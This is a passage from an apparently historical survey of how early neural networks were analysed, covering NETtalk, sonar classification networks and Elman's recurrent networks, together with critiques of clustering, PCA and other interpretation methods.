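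Rosenberg writes in his abstract that the network "appears to construct an articulatory model", but his spelling analysis supports a more modest description. The hidden layer's arrangement of vowels matched an articulatory map, and much of that match came from a regularity in the dictionary that he believed nobody had described before. Studying the network led him to this regularity in English spelling, though he then needed only the dictionary to confirm it.

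He also compared the hidden layer with the network's mistakes. The network rarely confused vowels with consonants, and it tended to confuse vowels that were close in place and height. This suggests that the distances between hidden patterns were somewhat related to the network's behaviour. The evidence is limited, though, because there were few errors to analyze, and the correlations of 0.87 for place and 0.85 for height narrowly missed significance. Spelling could also explain both the similarities between hidden patterns and the errors. Vowels that share most of their letters give the network similar inputs, which would make their hidden patterns similar and the vowels harder to tell apart.

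### The same network in Spanish

If the tree depends on spelling, a language with different spelling should give a different tree. In *Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development*, Tenorio, Tom and Schwartz (1989) built a network based on NETtalk, again with articulatory output codes, and trained versions of it on English and Spanish. Like Sejnowski and Rosenberg, they averaged the hidden activations for each letter-to-sound pair and clustered the averages by complete linkage.

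Vowel letters formed their own cluster in both languages, but the Spanish groups were more distinct. In Spanish, *a*, *i* and *u* each corresponded to one sound, while *e* and *o* each had two. The Spanish consonants also formed recognisable phonetic groups, such as nasals and voiced bilabials, but only a few of the English consonant groups were clear. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the Spanish pronunciations came from spelling rules, while the English ones came from recordings of first-grade children and included their errors and omissions. Either the use of rules or the children's mistakes could have made the Spanish groups more distinct.

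Tenorio and colleagues also drew trees at several stages of training. After two passes through the Spanish text, *a*, *e*, *i* and *o* formed a group, but *u* and *y* were still among the consonants. By the sixth pass, all the vowel letters were together. In the English network, the distance between the two most distinct clusters grew from 2.8 after five passes to 3.4 after 25. Clustering would have produced a tree at every stage, but the separation of the vowels developed with training, so it was not simply an effect of the method.

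### Words in the wrong cluster

All these trees were built from averages, which can hide differences between contexts. If a letter produces the hidden pattern (1, 0) in half its words and (0, 1) in the other half, its average is (0.5, 0.5), which none of the words produces. An analyst has to cluster the patterns from individual words to see whether the averages misrepresent them.

Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, did this with a reading network modelled on NETtalk. It had a window of 13 letters, 300 hidden units and a separate output unit for each phoneme. After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, including many irregular ones, it pronounced all of them correctly and scored 98.8% on 166 made-up words. He could therefore compare each method's picture of the hidden layer with a network known to have learned all its training words.

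He first clustered the averages for 65 letter-to-sound pairs. The tree looked sensible, with vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly in separate groups. But when he clustered 72 individual words containing the letter *i*, some were misplaced. "Give" joined "gibe" and "pint" joined "tint", although each pair has one long *i* and one short. Most words with a long *i* formed one group and most with a short *i* another, but the entire family of words like "bind" and "grind" was with the short-*i* words. An observer with only the tree would have concluded that the network had learned the usual rules and failed on the exceptions, although it pronounced the exceptions perfectly.

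Averages sometimes represented even ordinary words poorly. In a tree of words with *a* and *o*, the averages for the *a* sounds lay near the middle of their groups, but the averages for the *o* sounds seemed closer to one another than to the words they were meant to represent.

Bullinaria gave two reasons for the errors. The first was that most of the points were about equally far apart. The mean distance among the 65 averages was 4.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.6. When distances vary this little, small differences decide which groups merge. Similar distances may arise more easily in a space with 300 axes, where points have a lot of room to spread out, but even a network with 30 hidden units put exceptions in the wrong groups.

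The second was that the network does not use the distances between hidden vectors. Depending on its weights, an output unit can respond strongly to a small difference on one hidden unit and not at all to large differences on others. In the invented example above, suppose an output unit for "voiced" has a weight of 20 from the third hidden unit, weights of 0 from the other two, and a bias of −9. (NETtalk's output codes used "voiced" only for consonants, so this unit should be on for b and off for the other three sounds.) Its total input is 3 for b, −3 for p, −5 for a and −7 for e, so it comes on only for b, even though the tree places b right next to p.

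### Other ways of looking at the same points

Bullinaria tried several alternatives to clustering on the same network. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in activation space along which the points vary most, so that an analyst can plot the points along the first two or three. In the plot of averages, two directions were enough to separate vowels, consonants and silent letters, but they still put words such as "give" in the wrong group. The first three directions accounted for only 24% of the variance over all the training data, so a plot of two or three left out most of the differences between words.

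Multidimensional scaling arranges points on a page so that the rank order of the distances between them stays as close as possible to the original. It did this better than PCA. For the averages, the rank correlation with the original distances was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. Exceptions such as "give" still caused problems, but they now tended to appear at the edges of clusters, as close as possible to the clusters of similarly spelled regular words such as "gibe". Distance itself was a poor guide to what the network did, and a more accurate map of the distances could not correct that.

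Bullinaria then used discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates groups labelled by the analyst, here "long *i*" and "short *i*". With 160 words it separated the two sounds almost perfectly, but it did just as well when Bullinaria assigned the same words to two groups at random. When there are fewer points than axes, the method can find a direction that separates almost any groups, even meaningless ones.

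Using all 511 long and short examples in the training data made the true grouping look better than a random one. Along the best direction, differences between the groups accounted for 98% of the variation for the true groups and 61% for random groups. However, this direction failed to classify new words that the network pronounced correctly. Bullinaria then generated 14,766 words and made-up words, and adjusted the direction step by step until it put every one in the right group. Even then, the cases near the boundary were not those where the network's output was least certain, and the same procedure could find a direction that fitted randomly assigned groups.

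He preferred to use the directions the network had learned, which are given by its output weights. To compare the two *i* sounds, he plotted each word's total input to the output unit for long *i* against its total input to the unit for short *i*. "Give" and "pint" now fell on the correct sides. The words closest to the boundary tended to be exceptions such as "pint", words such as "hive" whose spelling pattern has another pronunciation (as in "give"), and words such as "wind" that have two pronunciations.

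The plot was bound to agree with the network's answers, because it showed the totals from which the output units computed them. It was useful because it showed how close each word came to being mispronounced. The method was easy to apply because this network had one hidden layer and one output unit for each phoneme. Unlike clustering, however, it cannot reveal similarities between words that the output weights do not pick up.

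In a 1994 conference paper, *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, Bullinaria concluded that clustering and the other traditional techniques "cannot be reliably used" for this network. In a later chapter, he allowed that clustering may still be useful for finding the main regularities in the data when the exceptions can be treated as noise. The division between vowels and consonants fits that description fairly well, but words like "give" and "pint" can't be treated as noise, because a reader of English also has to get them right.

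## The sonar classification study

Gorman and Sejnowski (1988), in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, studied networks that learned to tell a metal cylinder from a rock by their sonar echoes. They also published a companion paper in an IEEE journal that year. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could sort NETtalk's hidden patterns by letter and sound because linguists had already named the sounds, but sonar echoes have no comparable set of named parts.

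A network without hidden units can only weigh features that someone prepared for it. Sejnowski (1988), in *Neural Network Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that each problem may need different features, and that a way of training more than one layer of weights would reduce the need to code them by hand. If training found useful features of a sonar echo, an engineer might learn what they were by examining the hidden units.

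### From an echo to 60 numbers

The data consist of 208 returns, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from a roughly cylindrical rock. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the documentation for the data in a benchmark collection maintained by the computer scientist Scott Fahlman, explains how they were prepared. The sonar sent out a chirp, a pulse whose frequency rises. The returns came from many aspect angles (the directions from which the sound met the target), spanning 90 degrees for the cylinder and 180 degrees for the rock.

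Each return became 60 numbers between 0 and 1 that trace its spectral envelope. Each number gives the energy in one frequency band over a certain period. Because the chirp reaches its high frequencies last, the periods for the high bands come later. A hidden unit with large weights on the upper bands could therefore be responding to high frequencies or to the later part of the echo, and an analyst cannot tell which from the 60 numbers.

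The 60 input units fed a single layer of 2, 3, 6, 12 or 24 hidden units, which fed two output units, one for the cylinder and one for the rock. In another version, the inputs connected directly to the outputs. Gorman and Sejnowski trained each network by backpropagation for 300 passes, starting from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3. They treated any output error below 0.2 as zero, so a sonar return did not change the weights when both outputs were within 0.2 of their targets.

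### Two ways of dividing the returns

In their first design, Gorman and Sejnowski divided the returns at random into 13 groups of 16. They trained on twelve groups, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until every group had served as the test set, with ten runs for each. A few divisions gave poor scores, presumably because the test group contained angles that were scarce in the training data.

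The second design tried to balance the angles between the training and test sets. The data did not include detailed angle information, so Gorman and Sejnowski clustered the returns by the Euclidean distance between their lists of 60 numbers. They then split each cluster between a training set of 104 returns and a test set of 104, and ran each network ten times on this one split. The table gives each network's average percentage correct, from *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, and its number of weights and biases.

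| Hidden units | Weights and biases | Random design, test | Balanced design, training | Balanced design, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 128 | 81.9 | 96.2 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 191 | 82.0 | 98.1 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 380 | 83.5 | 99.4 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 758 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 1,514 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 89.2 |

Every network with hidden units did better in the balanced design, although that design provided only 104 training returns instead of 192. This suggests that the hidden units had learned features that depended on the aspect angle. A cylinder seen from the side may return a very different echo from the same cylinder seen end-on. If the units had learned a property of the metal that was the same from every direction, the choice of angles in the training set would have mattered much less.

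The evidence for this is fairly thin. The gap for the network with 12 hidden units is 5.7 percentage points. If we treat the returns as independent samples, the two scores have standard errors of about 2.5 and 2.9 points, so the gap is only about one and a half times their combined standard error. The other networks show gaps of similar size, but they all used the same balanced division, so they do not confirm the result independently.

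Clustering placed similar echoes in both the training and test sets, whether the similarity came from the angle or from something else, which would tend to make the test easier. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new return the label of the closest training return, scored 82.7% on the same data. If that figure comes from the balanced division, the classifier labelled 86 of the 104 test returns correctly, compared with an average of 94 for the network with 12 hidden units. In that case, matching similar echoes could account for much of the network's score, but not all of it.

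### What the hidden units added

The weak scores in the first row make it tempting to compare this task with exclusive-or, which no network without hidden units can solve. They do not show that the cylinder and the rock need hidden units in that sense. With 60 inputs and a bias, an output unit has 61 adjustable numbers with which to place a flat boundary between the classes. For 104 points that have no special alignment, a standard counting result gives the fraction of all possible two-class labellings that some flat boundary can separate:

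$$\frac{1}{2^{103}}\sum_{k=0}^{60}\binom{103}{k} \approx 0.96$$

So a flat boundary could probably have classified all 104 training returns correctly, unless the sonar labels were unusually hard to separate. The network without hidden units averaged only 79.3% on them, and its training score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, although the data stayed the same. Training had probably failed to find the best boundary. Hidden units clearly helped this training procedure reach a good solution, but that doesn't prove the task required them.

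The opposite problem arises in the larger networks. The one with 12 hidden units has

$$(60 \times 12) + 12 + (12 \times 2) + 2 = 758$$

weights and biases, or more than seven for every training return. Many quite different settings of those numbers could fit the training returns equally well. The score of 90.4% on other returns is good evidence that training had not simply memorized the 104 examples. It is no evidence that a second network, with different starting weights, would reach the same score through the same features.

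Some of the pattern in such weights may also be left over from the start of training. Hinton had used weight decay to remove such leftovers from his family-tree network. Nothing similar appears in the sonar documentation. Without it, the weights would have stopped changing once the output for every return was close enough to its target, because small errors counted as zero. A weight that had little effect on the output could stay near its random starting value and still appear in a diagram as a slight sensitivity to some frequency band.

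A network with three hidden units is easier to interpret than one with twelve because there are fewer units to explain, and it loses little accuracy. It averaged 87.6%, which is only about three fewer test returns classified correctly than with twelve. With 191 weights and biases, it still has more adjustable numbers than examples.

### Combining weights with activity

Gorman and Sejnowski combined weights with activity, used clustering to look for groups, and matched hidden units with features of the signal. Weights alone had been enough to rank the people in Hinton's family-tree network, where only one person unit was on at a time. In the sonar network, all 60 inputs can be active at once, each to a different degree, so a band's effect on a hidden unit depends on its energy as well as its weight. For example, a weight of 3 on a band with an energy of 0.05 adds 0.15 to the unit's total input,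 while a weight of 0.5 on a band with an energy of 0.9 adds 0.45. The smaller weight has the larger effect here, but it would look far less important in a Hinton diagram.

These contributions also distinguish some returns that produce the same activation in the unit. Suppose one return contributes 0.6 through a low band and nothing through a high one, and another does the reverse. The unit's total input is the same for both, so its activation does not separate them, but clustering the contributions would. This matters if echoes change with the angle, because a single unit could then help to detect the cylinder from the side by one set of bands and from the end by another, which the label "cylinder detector" would hide.

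Contributions can still mislead when neighbouring bands rise and fall together. If two bands always have the same energy, weights of +5 and −4 have the same effect as a single weight of +1. An analyst who sees two large contributions of opposite sign may describe the unit as comparing the bands, even though the bands never differ in these data.

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland described the activation space of the trained network's whole hidden layer as divided into a region for mines and a region for rocks (the metal cylinder stood in for a mine), each with a smaller area for a typical example, or prototype. He built on this picture a theory of explanation in which people understand a puzzling case by recognising it as an instance of a prototype they already know.

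Half of this picture follows from the network's accuracy. If we take the network's answer to be whichever output is larger, it chooses "cylinder" when

$$(w_C - w_R)\cdot h + (b_C - b_R) > 0$$

where $h$ is the vector of hidden activations, $w_C$ and $w_R$ hold the weights into the two output units, and $b_C$ and $b_R$ are the biases. This condition describes one side of a flat boundary. Any network of this design that classifies the returns well must therefore put most cylinders on one side and most rocks on the other. The prototypes are a further claim. They require the patterns for each object to gather around a typical case, and an object whose echo changes with the angle might instead produce several separate groups, with nothing typical in the space between them.

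### The network and the listeners

Gorman and Sejnowski also compared the network with trained human listeners, and reported in the abstract of the IEEE paper that the network had done better. The figures in *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks* do not support so strong a claim. Three trained listeners each classified 100 signals, chosen at random from the 208, and scored between 88% and 97%. The best network average on unseen returns was 90.4%, between the lowest and highest listeners' scores. In the random design, every network average was below the lowest listener's score.

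The network outscores all three listeners only on the returns it was trained on. Whether it is fairer to compare them on the training or the test returns depends on whether the listeners had already heard some of their test signals while learning the task, which the documentation does not make clear. The 12-unit network averages 95.1% over both halves of the balanced data, which is within the listeners' range. Each listener was tested on only 100 signals, so a score of 88% has a standard error of about three points. At most, these results show that the network and the listeners performed about equally well.

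The listeners may also have had an advantage, since they could have used information in the raw sound that the 60 numbers had lost. Similar scores would not show that people and networks used the same features of the signals. Gorman and Sejnowski also compared strategies, and a later project continued that comparison with new signals and more listeners.

The ARD Corporation carried out this project for the US Office of Naval Research and described it in *Signal Feature Analysis Using Neural Networks & Psychoacoustics* (1993). The researchers placed hollow metal targets on the sandy bottom of a water tank and recorded their echoes. The targets were brass or steel, had thick or thin walls, and lay at one of three angles to the sonar beam. Navy sonar personnel and college students then tried to judge each property by ear. Both groups could judge only the angle better than chance, so the researchers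 also recorded the sounds the targets made in air when struck with metal, plastic or wood. Listeners could identify the material, the thickness and the striker from these recordings better than chance, and the Navy group did better than the students.

To infer what the best Navy listeners were attending to, the researchers counted how often each listener mistook one class of signal for another. They turned these counts into a three-dimensional map using multidimensional scaling, which Bullinaria also used on his reading network. Signals that were easily confused lay close together on the map. The researchers then looked for hidden units whose activations ordered the classes as one of the dimensions did. They found at least two such units for every dimension and examined the units' weights to see how they worked.

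Some of the matches were easy to interpret. One dimension for the underwater echoes separated targets at 90 degrees from the rest, apparently by the large burst of sound they returned. Two hidden units in networks trained on the waveform over time used the same burst. For the struck targets, one dimension followed how quickly the ringing died away, and two hidden units measured this too. In networks trained on frequencies, units responded instead to the spread of the spectrum, which was closely related to the rate of decay.

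Training with added noise made the resemblance clearer. In the networks that received the signal over time, the units closest to the human dimensions had learned from noisy signals and used almost the same strategy as the listeners. Units that had learned from clean signals used more complicated versions of that strategy. This may be because noise blurs the small details a network might otherwise rely on, leaving the large features that people can also hear.

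Some of these matches may be due to chance. Each signal set had only twelve classes (two materials, two thicknesses, and three angles or strikers). With twelve points, about one in twenty unrelated units would have a correlation with a given dimension stronger than 0.58 in either direction by chance, and the researchers had many units to search because they trained many networks. They also found strong correlations between dimensions that seemed to depend on timing and units that received only frequencies. Two processes can evidently rank the twelve classes similarly while using different information, so it was also necessary to inspect the weights.

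The difference in accuracy also limits how much strategy the networks and listeners could have shared. Ordinary backpropagation networks with four or six hidden units identified the material and thickness of the underwater targets with 95 to 100% accuracy, while the listeners were no better than chance at either, so these networks must have used information that the listeners missed. The networks' scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the weights that did best on the validation signals and then reported the score on those same signals. A different design, which took in the signal through a series of time windows, behaved more like the listeners. It judged angle fairly well but was barely above chance on material and thickness, and its errors produced a map whose dimensions matched the listeners'.

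Networks with no hidden units also did very well on the underwater signals, so the researchers suggested that the task might be linear. This result gives little support to the idea that sonar classification requires hidden features. Networks with two hidden units often did worse than networks with none, because all the information had to pass through a very narrow layer.

### Other ways of reading sonar weights

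In *Analysis of weights in a layered network for classifying active sonar returns*, Coughlin, Baran and Harrison (1992) asked where in the network learning took place. They recorded echoes from a target in a test tank, turning it 1.8 degrees at each step, and trained a network on 33 echoes spaced 5.4 degrees apart. The network then classified each echo in the larger set by whether the sound had arrived closer to broadside (from the side) or to end-fire (along the target's length), and it was typically right more than 90% of the time.

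The task is relevant to the earlier gap between random and balanced designs because it shows that echoes from one object can carry considerable information about the angle. The test was easy, though, because with that spacing an echo between two training angles was never more than 1.8 degrees from one of them.

Coughlin and colleagues varied the number of hidden units and measured what fraction of the weights into and out of the hidden layer changed during training. Their hidden units were binary, and they used an older error-correction procedure devised by Frank Rosenblatt rather than modern backpropagation. This count can show whether the hidden units themselves have changed. If the incoming weights hardly move, the units remain more or less random detectors, and the network learns mostly by changing the weights from those units to the output. An analyst who named features from the incoming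 weights would then be naming patterns that came from the random starting values. The count can't show what a unit responds to, and it treats small and large weight changes alike.

DeMetz and Brooks (1993), in *Insight into the learning process of neural networks for classifying acoustic signatures*, used simulated target signatures. This gave them a clearer standard of comparison, because they knew exactly what signal the network was supposed to find. They alternated signal and noise during training and drew contour plots of the weights between the input and hidden layers to follow how they developed in response.

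They compared the result with a matched filter, a classical device for finding a known signal in noise. A matched filter multiplies the incoming signal, point by point, by a template of the expected signal and adds up the products. A hidden unit computes its total input the same way, apart from its bias, with its weights as the template. The comparison is difficult because a template may be spread over several hidden units, none of which resembles it closely.

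DeMetz and Brooks dealt with this by singular value decomposition, which rewrites the whole matrix of input-to-hidden weights as

$$W = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each $v_k$ is a pattern over the inputs, each $u_k$ is the pattern it produces over the hidden units' total inputs, and $s_k$ is the strength of the connection between them. If one $s_k$ is much larger than the rest, the layer as a whole responds mainly to one input pattern, which the analyst can compare with the known signature. DeMetz and Brooks reported that the decomposition gave insight into how a trained network resembles a matched filter.

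This approach avoids labelling individual units, and it works best when theory already gives the expected answer. For a known signal in simple random noise, engineers know that a matched filter is the right solution. But the cylinder and the rock were each recorded from many angles and had no single signature, so nobody could say in advance what template a good network should contain.

### From case study to benchmark

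Sejnowski contributed the sonar data to Fahlman's collection, and they were used for many years to test learning algorithms. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks* suggests using them to measure learning speed, the final quality of learning and the ability to generalise. The documentation cites the hidden-unit paper by its full title, but it reports only how the experiments were run and how accurate the classifiers and listeners were. It omits the signal features that Gorman and Sejnowski had matched with hidden units.

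Later copies of the data set include the same selection. A version from OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning data sets, repeats the network scores, the nearest-neighbour result and the listeners' range, followed by a note about relabelled classes. A researcher who downloads it can try to beat the network's 90.4% accuracy without knowing that the original study was about what the hidden units had learned.

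Later researchers could compare accuracy more easily than they could check an interpretation of a hidden unit. Anyone with the 208 returns and the same division of them can score any kind of classifier and compare the result with the table. Checking an interpretation requires the trained weights, or a new network whose units may not correspond to the old ones, and the data files contained only the returns and their labels. Some researchers were still interested in what hidden units learn. Park, Murata and Amari cited the study in 2004 in work on improving generalisation, but Roelfsema and van Ooyen cited it in 2005 in work on how networks can learn internal representations through reinforcement.

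## Tracing the states of recurrent networks

The networks described so far received each input all at once. A letter outside NETtalk's seven-letter window could not affect the answer. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, pointed out other drawbacks of a fixed window. Something has to store the input until the window is full, and no pattern can be longer than the window. A pattern that shifts by a few places also becomes a very different input. The vectors 011100000 and 000111000 both contain three 1s in a row, but they have a 1 in the same position only once.

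His alternative was to give the network access to its own previous state.

### How a simple recurrent network works

Elman's design, the simple recurrent network, adds a set of context units to the usual three layers, one for each hidden unit. The context units start at 0.5. The first input and the context units together activate the hidden units, which activate the output units. During training, backpropagation then adjusts the weights. Finally, the network copies each hidden activation to its context unit, and the next input arrives. In symbols:

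$$h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b), \qquad y_t = f(Vh_t + c)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the vector of hidden activations, and $y_t$ is the output. $W$, $U$ and $V$ are the weight matrices from the input, context and hidden units, $b$ and $c$ are biases, and $f$ is the logistic function.

Earlier inputs can affect the output only through $h_{t-1}$, so two sequences that end in the same input but require different predictions must produce different hidden states. If two sequences produce the same hidden state, the network will respond identically to everything that follows.

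Elman first tried the design on a version of exclusive-or spread out in time. The input was a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it, and a network with two hidden units had to predict the next bit at each step. When the second bit of a group is 0, the third equals the first, so the hidden state has to preserve the first bit. After 600 passes through the stream, the error dropped at every third bit, the only one that could be predicted. The outputs showed that the network was predicting the exclusive-or of the last two bits at every step, even when the next bit was random. One hidden unit responded strongly when the bits repeated and the other when they alternated, unlike the hidden units in the ordinary exclusive-or networks described earlier.

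### Word classes from word order

In a larger simulation, a network was trained to predict the next word. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs, using 15 templates, such as a human noun followed by a verb of eating and a food. It then joined the sentences into a stream of 27,354 words without marking the boundaries between them. Each word had its own input unit, so the input did not indicate which words were alike. The network had 31 input units (two were spare), 31 output units, and 150 units in each of the hidden and context layers. Training consisted of six passes through the stream.

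Nobody could predict the next word with certainty, because many verbs can follow "woman". Elman therefore compared the network's output vector with a vector of how often each word had followed the same beginning of a sentence in the training data. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors averaged 0.916, where 1 would mean that the proportions matched exactly.

He then fixed the weights, ran the stream through the network again and averaged the hidden vectors for each of the 29 words. When he clustered the averages, nouns and verbs formed the two main branches. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Foods and breakable things also had their own groups.

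The sentence templates contained these classes, but the network received only the resulting word order, with no information about what the words referred to. "Dragon", "monster" and "lion" formed a group because they appeared in similar positions with similar verbs. The label "large animals" is the analyst's description of that group.

The averaging may have helped to produce the tree. Each hidden state depends partly on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words. Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that their average states could therefore be similar even if the network had learned nothing. In response, Elman clustered all the individual states, and reported that the main branches were the same and that no occurrence of a word appeared in another word's branch. This rules out misplaced words of the kind Bullinaria found in his reading network, but it doesn't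 fully answer Plate's objection, because a later study of an artificial grammar showed that even an untrained recurrent network can keep the occurrences of one input together. Clustering the states of an untrained network on the same sentences would have been a more direct test.

Another experiment has a similar ambiguity. Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the trained network without further learning. The average state for "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. He compared this to a person guessing the meaning of a new word from its context. However, "zog" followed the same words that "man" had, so the averaging problem could also have brought their states close together.

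Individual states contained more than the word's identity. Occurrences of "boy" at the beginning of a sentence mostly grouped apart from those at the end, and "girl" showed the same division. But a tree discards the order in which the states occurred, so it cannot show how one leads to the next.

### Finding useful directions with PCA

To draw a path through a space with dozens of axes, an analyst has to choose a few directions to plot. PCA, which Bullinaria used on his reading network, subtracts the average from every point, calculates how the coordinates vary together, and finds perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the variance each accounts for.

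Suppose a network has two hidden units and four states: (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.8). The average is (0.5, 0.5). After subtracting it, each unit has a variance of 0.05, and the average product of the two coordinates, their covariance, is 0.04. These numbers form the covariance matrix:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0.04 \\ 0.04 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = 0.09\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = 0.01\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

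The first principal component is the diagonal along which the two units rise together. It accounts for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.10, or 90%. The second is the perpendicular diagonal, along which one unit rises as the other falls, and it accounts for the remaining 10%.

A plot of the first component alone would place the two middle states at the same point, because they differ only along the second. If one state followed a singular noun and the other a plural noun, the plot would hide the distinction the network needed to choose the next verb.

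### Paths through sentences with relative clauses

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) used PCA to study a network that had to predict words in more complicated sentences. The vocabulary had 23 items, including nouns, verbs, "who" and a full stop. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number, and each verb required, allowed or excluded an object. Relative clauses could separate a subject from its verb, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats".

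The network had 70 hidden units. Training began with 10,000 simple sentences and continued with three more sets of the same size, in which 25%, 50% and 75% of the sentences were complex. The network made five passes through each set. In earlier attempts, networks trained on the full mixture from the start had failed to learn the task. On new sentences, the average cosine between the network's predictions and the actual frequencies was 0.852.

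After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a verb that agreed with "boys", even though "Mary" was closer. "Chases" normally needs an object after it, but the network did not predict a noun there, because "boys" was already the object. The hidden state must therefore have carried information about "boys" through the relative clause. PCA could show where in activation space that information was.

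Elman recorded the hidden state after each word and plotted its position along the principal components. The second component reflected the subject's grammatical number. For "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the paths separated at the first noun and came together after the verb, when the subject's number no longer mattered. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and its plural counterpart, the paths stayed apart through the relative clause and converged only at the main verb. Neither of these longer sentences had appeared in training.

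The first and eleventh components showed how deeply a clause was embedded. A simple sentence traced a characteristic path from subject to verb to object. A relative clause traced a similar path shifted to one side, and a clause nested inside it traced one shifted further. The pattern became less distinct after about three levels. This loss of detail hurt predictions more when the main verb came after the embedded clauses, because the network still had to retain the subject.

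With 70 components, there are 2,415 possible pairs to plot, and someone who looks through many of them may find an appealing pattern by chance. Elman found the same pattern in every sentence with the same grammatical form, which makes a coincidence less likely. The plots show that the network's state varies along the eleventh component with depth, but Elman did not test whether changing the state along that component would change the predictions, so the output units may not depend on it. The network distinguished between levels even in sentences like "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", where the level makes no difference to the next word.

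### The objection from structured thought

Elman was partly replying to a 1988 objection from Fodor and Pylyshyn. They argued that thoughts have constituents, much as sentences contain phrases, and that mental processes operate on those constituents. In a classical symbol system, the expression "A and B" contains "A". A single operation can take any expression of the form "P and Q" and produce P, however complicated P is. In their example of a connectionist machine, one node stands for "A and B" and activates another that stands for "A". The first node does not contain the second, although a diagram might label it "A and B".

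Spreading a representation over many units does not solve this problem. The parts of a pattern over 70 units are the activations of the individual units, but a constituent must itself represent something that can appear in other representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw no reason to expect a pattern to have such constituents merely because it was distributed.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence was what they called systematicity. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". On a classical account, this follows because both sentences have the same form, with the same parts in different positions. If a mind stored each sentence as an unstructured whole, learning one would not guarantee understanding the other, just as memorising one page of a phrase book does not guarantee knowing the next. A network might learn both sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted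 an explanation of why the two abilities go together.

*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes their argument as a dilemma, in which a network whose representations lack structure can only form associations, which are not enough to explain thought, while a network whose representations have structure merely implements a classical system. Chater and Oaksford replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that connectionists had made many attempts at structured representation, so the need for structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

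Elman's trajectories suggested a kind of structure without classical constituents. The network's state after "boy" depended on whether "boy" was a subject or an object and on which clause it belonged to, but these differences were regular across sentences. Elman compared words to the numbers dialled into a combination lock. Each number moves the lock to a position that also depends on the numbers before it, so the final position reflects the whole sequence but doesn't contain the numbers as separate parts.

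Elman's result is a good answer to the claim that a distributed state cannot encode grammatical relations, but a weaker one to the argument from systematicity. The grammar allowed the same nouns to appear as subjects and objects, so the network was trained on each noun in both roles. A stricter test would restrict some nouns to one role during training and then present them in the other. Elman acknowledged that he had tested generalisation only in a limited way. The network also learned to predict words without learning what the sentences meant, so it never had to represent who loved whom.

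The two sides also disagreed about what the depth limit meant. People struggle with sentences such as "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away", and Elman thought gradual limits like this favoured networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory and held that the underlying grammatical knowledge has no fixed limit. Elman's results don't settle the disagreement, because a classical system with limited memory could fail on the same sentences.

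### Recurrent networks as state machines

Simpler languages allow a more exact comparison between a network and a set of rules. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state and the next input symbol determine its next state, and it has no other memory. If a network behaves like a finite automaton, its hidden states should fall into groups that correspond to the automaton's states.

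Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, tested this with an artificial grammar that psychologists had used to study human learning. The grammar generated strings from a set of five letters by following labelled arrows between nodes. Each letter appeared on two arrows with different possible successors, so a network could not predict the next letter from the current one alone. They trained a network with three hidden units on 60,000 strings. The network then correctly judged whether each of 70,000 random strings was grammatical (0.3% were), and it predicted the right successors throughout grammatical strings more than 100 letters long.

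Clustering grouped the hidden states by node of the grammar, regardless of which letter had led to the node. Within each group, the states also divided according to the earlier letters. The network therefore kept information about the path to a node even when the path made no difference to its predictions, whereas the state of a finite automaton does not record how it was reached.

That extra information could be useful in another task. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on strings limited to eight letters. After TSSXXV, either P or V could follow, and the network gave them activations of 0.54 and 0.48. After TSSSXXV, which is one letter longer, only V could follow without exceeding the limit, and the network gave P an activation of 0.02 and V an activation of 0.97.

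They also tracked how the states developed during training on a simplified grammar. Before training, the states were already grouped by letter, with small differences that depended on the preceding letters. After 100 passes, these differences had almost disappeared. The weights from the input units were still changing, so the context patterns changed too, and the network could not yet learn anything stable from them. Once each letter had a consistent hidden pattern, the context units reliably recorded the previous letter. The network could then combine two letters in one state, and later three or more. Because training did not send errors back to earlier steps, information that was useless for the next prediction tended to fade before it could become useful.

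### Extracting a machine

Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned the comparison into a procedure that produced an automaton from a trained network. Their networks received strings of 0s and 1s and had to accept or reject each one at the end. They used second-order networks, in which each weight multiplies a product of a hidden activation and an input:

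$$h_i(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, h_j(t)\, x_k(t)\Big)$$

Only one input unit is on at a time, so each symbol selects its own set of weights between the old hidden state and the new one. This closely resembles an automaton, where each symbol has its own set of moves between states.

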